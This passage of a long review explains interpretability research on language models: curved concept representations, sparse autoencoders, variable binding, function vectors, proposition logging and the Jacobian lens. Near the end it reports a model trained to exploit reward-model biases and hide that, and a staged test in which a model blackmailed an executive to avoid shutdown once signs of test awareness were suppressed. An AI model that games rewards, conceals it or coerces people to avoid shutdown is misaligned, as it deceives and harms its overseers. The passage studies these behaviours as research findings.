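They also tested whether time of day might fill the gaps between days, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves the activation toward Tuesday. The phrase did move it that way, but by at most about 6 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. "Very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

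Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days on the circle either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved along the line from one day toward the centre, rather than around the circle. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted a shift that the preceding words caused in all seven days together. That shift accounted for most of the apparent scatter in the original activations.

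In programming terms, the day of the week now looks like a list of seven allowed values arranged in a cycle, rather than a continuous number that wraps around. This doesn't refute the results for temperature. Text can mention 75 degrees as easily as 70 or 80, so real inputs also fall between the averages. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Repeating their early-layer test on temperature or colour would test how far the smooth results hold.

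### Adding points on several manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum with one point from each active concept's manifold:

h = b + p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, p₁ is a point on the first concept's manifold, p₂ is a point on the second's, and so on. Only a few of the possible concepts contribute to any one activation.

The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every concept's manifold is a ray from zero. Each point on a ray along a vector v is xv for some amount x, so the activation is the earlier sum of concept vectors. The new model can also combine rays with curved manifolds. If the first two coordinates represent the day and the third represents Frenchness, a text about something French on a Thursday might have the activation (−0.90, 0.43, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (−0.90, 0.43, 2). The researchers use the model to work out what an SAE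 would do if networks satisfied it exactly, but they don't claim that networks do.

An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features covers the whole manifold. For the circle of days, the SAE could use two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and add a fixed vector of (−1, −1) so that the amount of each feature is never negative. Monday is then 2 of the first feature and 1 of the second, and Thursday is 0.10 of the first and 1.43 of the second. Neither feature has an obvious meaning alone, but the two amounts together identify the day.

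In *tiling*, different features cover different parts of the manifold. In its purest form, which the researchers call shattering, each day has its own feature. The SAE's penalty on amounts favours this solution because a feature pointing straight at Monday needs an amount of only 1, while the two shared features need a total of 3.

*Dilution* is a messier form of tiling in which several features are active for each value and the active sets overlap. Monday might activate features 1, 2 and 3, and Tuesday features 2, 3 and 4. Bhalla and colleagues found mostly dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. Their reconstructions of a manifold kept improving as they used more features, well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

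They also proved a condition for capture. Suppose a manifold lies in k dimensions, and k of the SAE's directions span exactly those dimensions. Let μ be the largest overlap, ignoring sign, between any two directions on the SAE's whole list. If

μ < 1 / (2k − 1)

and the SAE rebuilds the manifold's points accurately, then those k directions capture it, up to an error of about the same size.

For a circle, k is 2 and the overlaps must be below 1/3. Seven features pointing at the seven days would break this condition, because neighbouring features have a cosine of 0.62. For the six-dimensional character curve, the limit is 1/11, or about 0.09. Even random directions would exceed it, since by the earlier estimate the worst pair among 32,768 of them in 4,096 dimensions overlaps by about 0.10. The proof also replaces the SAE's method of computing feature amounts with an idealised search that allows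 negative amounts. So the theorem describes a favourable case, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce it.

Tiling would help explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations share so few features. They could divide the same curve at different places, and both divisions could be correct. Consistent with this, Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAEs had quite different directions but arranged the values of a given manifold in similar ways.

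### Putting the features back together

If an SAE has split a concept among many features, a researcher has to find which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar directions, but features for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at when features are active. They recorded each feature as s = +1 when active and −1 when not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets:

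p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ab s_a s_b + Σ r_a s_a)

r_a accounts for how often feature a is active in general. J_ab measures how strongly features a and b tend to be active together, after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to occur together and negative if they exclude each other. Within a group, the J's are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution. The method groups features by the size of J and ignores its sign, because features that never occur together may well belong to the same concept, as with seven features that each represent a day of the week.

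In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, the method clearly separated the three concepts, while comparing directions did not. A simpler measure, how often one feature is active when another is, worked about as well. On a full SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers still call this kind of regrouping a workaround, because features with mixed roles blur the groups.

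A more direct approach is to build the groups into the method. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) replaced the SAE's single directions with small blocks of directions, each able to hold a whole curve or surface, and applied this to vision models. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) found that the blocks still split up curves and surfaces, with each block covering only a part. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) notes that training may not put a whole concept in a block even if the block has room for it, and tries using labelled objects in images to guide the grouping.

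### Whether manifolds replace directions

Every curve described here lies in a small linear subspace, with two dimensions for an ideal circle and six for the character count. Dot products, rotations and swaps of coordinates still work, as long as the researcher uses enough coordinates. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than that of Bhalla and colleagues, who argue that interpretability should take geometric objects rather than single directions as its basic units.

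The term "manifold" also implies more than anyone has shown. In mathematics, a manifold must be smooth everywhere, so seven clusters in a ring would not qualify. Bhalla and colleagues say in a footnote that their use of the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". Much of the evidence comes from a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, and from researchers at one company, Goodfire.

Many concepts don't have continuous values. Nothing lies between France and Japan in the way that 75 degrees lies between 70 and 80, and a yes/no concept such as "is French" may need only a direction. Bhalla and colleagues chose nine examples for their structure, yet they list four as lines (temperature, age, formality and sentence length) and a fifth, political bias, as varying along one dimension. A direction may be a good enough approximation for some of these, though not always. In experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues,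 distances along the curve of ages had a correlation of 0.999 with differences in the model's outputs, compared with only 0.36 for straight-line distances.

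## Combining concepts into relations and statements

Directions and curves can represent which concepts a text involves, but not how the concepts fit together. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" involve the same concepts in different roles.

### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents a scene by adding up one vector for each concept in it. Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (0.6, 0.8) and circle (0.8, −0.6). A red square and a blue circle then give

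(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) + (0, 1) + (0.8, −0.6) = (2.4, 1.2).

A blue square and a red circle also give (2.4, 1.2), because the order of addition makes no difference. The two scenes would have the same sum even if there were more dimensions and the directions for all four concepts were at right angles. To tell the scenes apart, the network also has to record which colour goes with which shape. Researchers call this binding.

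In code, records with named fields do this:

```
scene = [
    {"colour": "red",  "shape": "square"},
    {"colour": "blue", "shape": "circle"},
]
```

A network could instead have a separate direction for every combination, such as "red square". This works for a few colours and shapes, but to represent statements such as "Ann loves Pete" for a thousand names, the network would need almost a million directions and would have to learn each one separately.

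### The systematicity debate

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a famous 1988 paper by Fodor and Pylyshyn, centres on a similar problem in its attack on neural networks as a theory of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thinking requires structured symbols, a "language of thought". Their argument starts from what they called systematicity, the fact that being able to think one thing comes with being able to think related things. For example, anyone who can think that Ann loves Pete can also think that Pete loves Ann.

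Systematicity is easy to explain if a thought is an arrangement of symbols, since related thoughts use the same symbols and the same way of combining them. If each thought is a separate unit in a network, a mind could have one thought without the related ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks might describe how a brain implements a symbolic system, but not how thinking works.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that this assumes network researchers avoid structured representations, when many had tried to build them. But McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, raises a dilemma for networks that have such representations. A network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language of thought. This dilemma matters more for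 choosing a theory of the mind than for interpreting a trained network, where the question is whether the structure is there and how to find it.

### Tensor products

The best-known reply came from Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, and it is a way of binding vectors by multiplication. To bind red to square, multiply every entry of the red vector by every entry of the square vector and arrange the results in a grid. Then do the same for blue and circle, and add the grids:

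```
red ⊗ square      blue ⊗ circle      sum
0.6    0.8        0      0           0.6    0.8
0      0          0.8   −0.6         0.8   −0.6
```

A blue square and a red circle give a different sum, with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so the network can now distinguish the scenes.

The dot products of the rows with the square vector give the colour of the square in the first scene. The first row gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the second gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is red. Doing the same with the circle vector gives (0, 1), which is blue.

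This works because the square and circle vectors are at right angles. If circle were (1, 0), unbinding with the square vector would give (1, 0.6), which is red with some blue mixed in. Unbinding with (0, 1.25) instead would give exactly red, because its dot product is 1 with square and 0 with circle. But in two dimensions, no vector can isolate one of three shapes this way. Smolensky showed that recovery can be exact until a structure exceeds the network's capacity, after which accuracy declines gradually.

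Binding a vector of n numbers to one of m numbers takes a grid of n × m numbers, so binding two vectors the size of Gaperon's residual stream would take 4,096 × 4,096, or about 17 million. Nesting one structure inside another, as in "Ann believes that the square is red", multiplies this by 4,096 again, to about 69 billion. With short role vectors of ten numbers each, a grid of only 40,960 numbers can keep ten roles apart.

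Using shapes as roles also fails when a scene has a red square and a blue square, because unbinding "square" gives (1, 1), a mixture of the two colours. It works better to bind each object's colour and shape to a neutral vector, one for "first object" and another for "second object". Language models do something similar.

### Binding in language models

A transformer can spread its representation of a scene over several vectors, because each token position has its own. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how LLaMA models use these separate vectors. A typical prompt contained the statements that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in. A model can store in its parameters that Paris is the capital of France, but it has to record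 the link between Alice and France in its activations, because that link is true only in this prompt.

They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to each activation:

activation at "France" = vector for France + country tag 1

activation at "Alice" = vector for Alice + name tag 1

Bob and Thailand get tag 2. To answer a question about Alice, the model selects the country whose tag matches hers. Addition is enough here only because the activations stay at separate positions. If the network added all four activations together, the total would be the same whichever person lived in France.

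To test this, the researchers estimated the difference between tags 1 and 2 by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries. Accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping the tags on both the countries and the names brought accuracy back to at least 97%, and adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

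The tags also work across tasks. In prompts with three people, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for tags from the same task and 33% for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested, but they found a different mechanism on one question-answering task.

Later researchers suggested that the tags record order, a mechanism that *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) calls an "order ID". *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that lists the fruit in boxes A, B and C and asks what is in box B. In its middle layers, the model represents box B as second, moves this information to the last position, and uses it to retrieve the second fruit. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding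 that changing the positions of the activations barely affected the answers, since a tag can record that something came second without depending on where its activation is now.

### Three ways to look up an answer

Those studies mostly used short lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and found that order alone explains much less. They ran interchange interventions on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

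One base prompt reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. The researchers copied the activation at the last position from the source run into the base run. The new answer depends on what that activation carries:

| Mechanism | What the activation carries | Answer |
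|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

In programming terms, these are an array index, a dictionary key and a pointer. The question "Who loves tea?" shows why the reflexive mechanism is useful. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about the tea that follows. The model can instead follow a pointer stored in the activation at "tea" back to "Tim".

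A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" itself would produce the same output, so the researchers repeated the test with a source prompt whose answer, "cod", was not in the base prompt. The swap did not make the model output "cod" at the layer where they had found the pointer, as expected of a pointer with nothing to point to, but it did one layer later.

The positional mechanism worked well for the first and last groups in a list but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where it often led to a neighbouring group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score of each group i as

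score(i) = (a bell curve centred on the position) + (a bonus if i matches the name) + (a bonus if i matches the pointer).

This matched the probabilities from a small Gemma model with a score of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for treating all groups as equally likely. That score understates the role of position, because a bell curve over positions alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which member of the group the question asked for. With more filler text between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. The researchers suggest that this may be why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

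A network may not keep a record of which property belongs to which object between reading a fact and answering a question about it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested texts in which two objects each had one colour in reality and another in a painting. At the token for one object, that object's colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other object's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that the model goes back to the original text when a question requires it, like a program that searches a file each time instead of storing the result in a variable.

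Bindings can also change partway through a text, as when someone moves an apple to another box. Oh and Demberg identified a small group of attention heads that passes on the updated binding and uses it to answer questions (*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, June 2026). In Gemma models, the binding signal appears in both the queries and the keys of these heads, while in Llama models it is mainly in the keys. A tool that reads bindings in one model may therefore need changes before it works in another.

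### Variables in abstract rules

Tags for people and countries are still fairly close to the text, but an abstract rule requires a variable that could stand for anything. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern made from random words, such as "cat sun cat" and "pen hat pen", followed by an incomplete third, "cup leg". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "cup". Under the other pattern, ABB, it would be "leg". The model got 95% right, although the random words gave it no familiar associations to use.

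A program for this task needs two lines:

```
role = "A" if example[2] == example[0] else "B"
answer = query[role]
```

Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that together complete patterns of words, roughly as follows. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words in each example and represent the last one as an A or a B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" predict whether the next word should be an A or a B. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that letter stands for in the incomplete example.

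To separate roles from words, the researchers copied activations between prompts in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other. They also removed the most important heads of any one type, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Removing the least important heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost all were gone. But the outputs of the first two types still carried some information about the specific words, so these variables are less abstract than `role` in the code.

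In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (November 2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out where such variables come from. They computed the average difference between activations for ABA and ABB, added it at the last word of the example, and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. This "flip rate" was near zero with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it was 5% for networks trained on two rules and 95% for networks trained on ten.

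In the most informative experiment, each word had a fixed role during training, with some always A and others always B. Networks could then solve the task by memorising words. Their accuracy on this data was nearly perfect, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. On a separate task of binding attributes to entities, similar training reduced the flip rate from 100% to 44%.

Architecture mattered much less. A plain MLP with no attention heads reached a 100% flip rate on both tasks, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer to learn the rule task. A high flip rate shows that a direction controls which rule the network applies, but not how the network applies it, which Li and Webb leave open for the MLP. Li and Webb's transformers, like the models Yang and colleagues studied, developed symbol abstraction heads, but they applied the rule by rotating activations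 instead of using the other two types of head.

These results pose a problem for both sides of the systematicity debate. Networks can learn something like variables without anyone building them in. But networks with the same architecture can also do well on their training data without learning them, so the architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why systematicity is guaranteed.

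### Operations as vectors

In many programming languages, a program can store a function in a variable and run it later:

```
operation = antonym
answer = operation("clean")
```

The first line only records which operation to use, without computing any antonym. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that language models have a rudimentary version of this. They gave models prompts with ten examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged the output of each attention head. They then ran the model on prompts with scrambled pairs, replaced one head's output at a time with its average, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raised it most. They used ten heads for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

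Adding a function vector to the activation for a single word makes the model perform the task without any examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences that asked what a word means.

A function vector selects an operation, which later layers carry out. For antonyms, the vector could hardly be the operation itself. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold", adding it again should turn "cold" back into "hot", so 2v would have to be zero, and therefore v would too. Function vectors also had much less effect when researchers added them in late layers, which is consistent with later layers carrying out the operation.

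Programs can also combine functions. Todd and colleagues tried to build "give the capital of the last country in this list" from simpler tasks:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

With this vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples of the task. The same method reached only 7% accuracy for the antonym of the last word and 6% for its French translation, so it is not a general way to compose functions.

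Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads are largely the heads that produce function vectors (the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82). But function vectors also depend on how the prompt is written, which is evidence against treating one as the abstract concept of an operation. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (February 2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson extracted function vectors for seven relations from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, and found that vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles across the two formats. In one example, steering Llama 3.1 70B toward the antonym of "salty" with a vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from French prompts instead favoured the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts favoured an opening bracket.

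The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, even when the format differed. Vectors from these heads favoured "sweet" in all three cases, though their steering effects were usually weaker. In all four models, none of the five best heads of this kind were among the five best for function vectors. So the models have a more abstract representation of "opposite", but it isn't the main one they use to complete the task. In program code, by contrast, a function stored in a variable is the same function no matter where the program got it.

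### Propositions and attitudes

Binding can produce the content of a statement, such as "Alice lives in Paris", but it doesn't determine what the network does with that content. When the concept "war" is active, the network may be representing that there is a war, that there isn't one, or that there is one in a story it is writing.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes concepts, such as war, from propositions, such as that there is a war, and from attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting and supposing. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to identify the proposition, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The system's attitude to the proposition also matters, since believing that a war has started is very different from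 having a war as a goal.

Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, proposes as a challenge for the field what he calls thought logging. A second system would take in the facts about a network's computation and produce a running list of its attitudes. Part of a log might look like this:

```
judge (credence 0.95):  there is no war
suppose:                there is a war
goal:                   no war breaks out
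```

A list of active concepts could contain "war" in all three cases.

A complete log might be endless, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes active at the time, or only the most significant ones. The log also requires a theory of what makes an internal state a belief about war, which is harder to provide. Philosophers' theories mostly rely on what information the state carries, how the system uses it, or both. These two factors correspond to what probes and interventions test, and Chalmers notes that few people expect either factor to be sufficient alone.

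The log would also have to include propositions that nobody had thought to look for. Ordinary probes can't find these, and SAEs mostly find single concepts. Chalmers describes a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues that uses binding to find whole propositions. One probe detects names, another detects countries, and a third determines which are bound together, giving outputs such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The method doesn't need a separate probe for every pair, but it works only for kinds of statement that the researchers chose in advance.

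None of these methods reliably identifies attitudes. Chalmers suggests that a network might have features for attitudes and bind them to propositions, much as it binds countries to names. The experiment with real and painted colours tests a small part of this idea, since the model has to distinguish what is true from what is only depicted. The "factual" direction that reversed during role-play shows that a method could easily confuse belief with pretence. Models that reason in text already write something like a log, sometimes with goals and probabilities, but that text can misstate the model's reasons or omit important attitudes.

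One objection to the project is that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs or desires. Chalmers replies that researchers can use a broader notion of attitude that doesn't require a mind. Even a thermostat in some sense represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. Another objection is that content depends on the outside world as well as on the network, so what "water" means in a system depends on which liquid the system has been in contact with. Chalmers thinks a log could, for most purposes, use a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

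The thermostat reply avoids a debate about minds, but it also shows why attitudes are hard to log. A thermostat's sensor holds the current temperature and its dial holds the goal, so the two are easy to tell apart. A language model's residual stream has no such separate parts, and it may carry the model's own aims and predictions along with the aims of the characters the model is writing about.

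## Reading a network's concepts in words

A probe can find only the concept its builder chose, and a sparse autoencoder produces features that someone still has to label. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods that turn an activation directly into words. The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of tokens, and a natural language autoencoder writes a few paragraphs describing the activation.

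### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens builds on an older method, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well near the end of a network but less well earlier on, because it relies on a concept having the same direction in every layer.

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, the unembedding's row for "France" is (0, 1), and a middle layer represents France along (1, 0). The later layers rotate every activation by a quarter turn, which sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). For a middle-layer activation of (2, 0), the logit lens takes the dot product with the "France" row, gets 0, and misses the concept. If we apply the quarter turn first, the activation becomes (0, 2) and the dot product is 2.

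Real layers do something different to every input, so no single rotation can stand in for them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, uses an average instead. For a given layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to the activation at one position, t, would change the final layer's activation at that position and at each later one, t′. The result is a matrix called a Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the final activation's i-th number per unit of change in the original's j-th number. They then averaged these matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts:

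J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t

Averaging over many prompts separates a direction's usual effect from its effect in one prompt. In a question about a capital, a small push toward France might mostly raise the score of "Paris", and in a question about money it might raise the score of "euro". Over many prompts these effects should largely cancel out, leaving a general tendency to make the model output "France", either now or later in the text.

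To read an activation h, the lens computes

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

where W_U is the unembedding, norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before it, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Replacing J with a matrix that changes nothing gives the logit lens. In the two-number example, J is the quarter turn.

The rows of W_U · J are the J-lens vectors, one per token at each layer. In the example, the J-lens vector for "France" is (1, 0), the direction the middle layer uses.

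Another method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps. That makes sense, because the best prediction from an activation containing "France" includes what later layers usually compute from it. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change to the activation, which barely alters the later layers' calculations, so it picks up less of what they compute.

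### The J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, so with enough J-lens vectors one could build almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as all the points reachable by adding at most k J-lens vectors in positive amounts, with k usually no more than 25. In a plane with three J-lens vectors and k = 1, the J-space is just three rays from zero, even though the three vectors together span the plane.

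The sum has the same form as an SAE's, but its directions already have names because they come from the vocabulary. It leaves out most of the activation. In the layers where the lens works best, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, and together they explain at most 10 percentage points more of the variation in activations than the same number of random directions would.

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth. Up to about layer 38 the lens gives mostly noise, and after about layer 92 it mostly gives the next token. In between, it often lists words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers compare these middle layers to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position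 on whether models have experiences.

### Swapping hidden steps

The researchers used swaps to test whether the model uses a word that appears in the lens or the word is only a by-product. J-lens vectors overlap, so a dot product with one also picks up some of the others. The researchers therefore calculated how much of each of two vectors the activation contained, then exchanged the amounts.

For example, if the vector for "France" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "China" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation (3.6, 0.8, 5) contains 3 of France and 1 of China, plus a remainder of (0, 0, 5). After the exchange, it contains 1 of France and 3 of China plus the same remainder, which gives (2.8, 2.4, 5).

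In 50 two-hop questions, replacing the J-lens vector for the unstated middle term with one for another term of the same kind made the model's top answer match the new term in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When "ant" replaced "spider", for example, the model output "6", so later layers had retrieved the number of legs an ant has. Had the model output "ant" instead, that would have been unsurprising, because J-lens vectors are chosen for their effect on output words.

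In a review of the paper that Anthropic requested, Neel Nanda considered whether models might answer questions like the champagne one without a middle step, by combining a general association with France and "capital city". If so, swapping France would just be a weak way of swapping Paris, and the two swaps should work at the same depths. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle term took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely. But when he repeated the experiment on another model, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the two-step account may not hold for every question or model.

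Multi-step arithmetic shows the order more clearly. Opus 4.5 received the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last position, 21 reached the top of the lens's list at around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came first only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the numbers affected the answer at the same depths. The boundaries may be less sharp than they look, since the researchers sampled only 25 layers.

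The researchers also tested whether the J-space part of a concept affects the model's answers more than its small size would suggest. For 90 two-hop questions, they computed a vector for the middle term from averages, without using the lens, and split it in two. The J-space part held roughly 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping only that part produced the expected answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping only the rest. When they swapped the rest and also held the J-space amounts at their original values, so that later layers could not write the new concept into J-space, the expected answer appeared 6% of the time.

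This is strong evidence that the J-space part matters, but weaker evidence that the rest of the vector has no effect. An average over prompts also picks up other things those prompts share, and these would end up in the rest.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Swaps also show where the network uses a concept without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

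The character count, which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents as a curve, behaves similarly in Sonnet 4.5. When the model was only deciding where to break a line, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect on the break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model was using a count to break lines, but someone relying on the lens would have concluded that it had none.

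To suppress the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for tokens the intact model was about to output. Removing them over the widest range of layers brought accuracy on two-hop questions close to zero. Performance on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

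The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. But the tasks on which performance held up mostly involve choosing between options or copying from a text, while most of those on which it fell require the model to produce its own response. Performance also fell on trivia questions, which need little reasoning. Whether the model has to produce its own response may therefore explain part of the result.

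### Shared interfaces

Nanda begins explaining why a network would keep concepts in a form that one fixed matrix per layer can read with the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Earlier work suggests that models retrieve stored facts about Jordan as soon as they process his surname, before the text has indicated that the sentence is about sport. They add both "basketball" and "Chicago" to the residual stream because either might be useful later.

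Many names lead to "basketball", and many later parts of the network might use that concept, so it is simplest if they all share one direction for it. Programmers similarly agree on an interface so that any function can supply a country and any other can use it, regardless of its source. A concept that only one part writes and only one part reads doesn't need a shared direction, so the lens could easily miss it.

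Measurements of the parameters support this account. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the output directions of single neurons hardly more than random ones. According to Anthropic, in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones.

The interface needn't involve vocabulary, though. Nanda suspects that tokens work because at least some later parts of the model use a concept by making the model output its name, which pulls the shared direction toward that token. He thinks the lens approximates a working memory that also holds concepts that have no token.

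He also distinguishes methods that find variables from methods that find algorithms, and puts the lens in the first group. In the champagne code, it could show that `country` holds "France" at a certain layer, but not the line that looked up the country. In the arithmetic example, the order 21, 42, 49 fits the natural way of working out the sum, but the lens does not show how the network multiplied by two.

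### Noise and replications

The list of tokens can mislead. "Prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to realise that they belong together. More generally, the lens does not show which concepts are bound to each other, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whose legs they are.

A word can also appear because it is related to the topic. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens gave "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few more words, nearly all of the list's 80 animals appeared, including those the model had not yet read. With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read appeared at a time. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those are noise or concepts that nobody has recognised.

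Nanda expects these errors to matter more for interventions than for reading, since a swap adds the wrong parts of a vector along with the right ones. He considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. One of his favourite examples is a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. Even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias", while the logit lens showed neither.

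Nanda was less convinced by an experiment on blackmail. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, but it never did in 180 runs. After the researchers removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it tried in 13 of 180. They concluded that the model had behaved well partly because it suspected a test. But removing those vectors also makes the model less likely to write the words in its reasoning. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Nanda points out that this change in the written reasoning could by itself affect what the model decides to do.

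The method is easy to reproduce. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 short prompts and reproduced several of the main findings. According to Nanda, the paper's own tests show that a lens built from ten prompts works almost as well as one built from a thousand.

They also found that some Chinese phrases, which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, appeared in the lens after ambiguous lines such as "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break. One of these phrases means "what does it mean", and "song" or "poem" appeared soon after. Subtracting the phrases' vectors made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. The results are preliminary, and steering can damage a model in ways that are hard to rule out. If they hold up, the network has a variable for an operation it is about to carry out, and the lens would show at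 least a small part of its algorithm.

A commenter on the review reported a less favourable test, which was to detect when a smaller Qwen model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, and a method based only on which words appeared in the transcript scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the commenter had required in advance.

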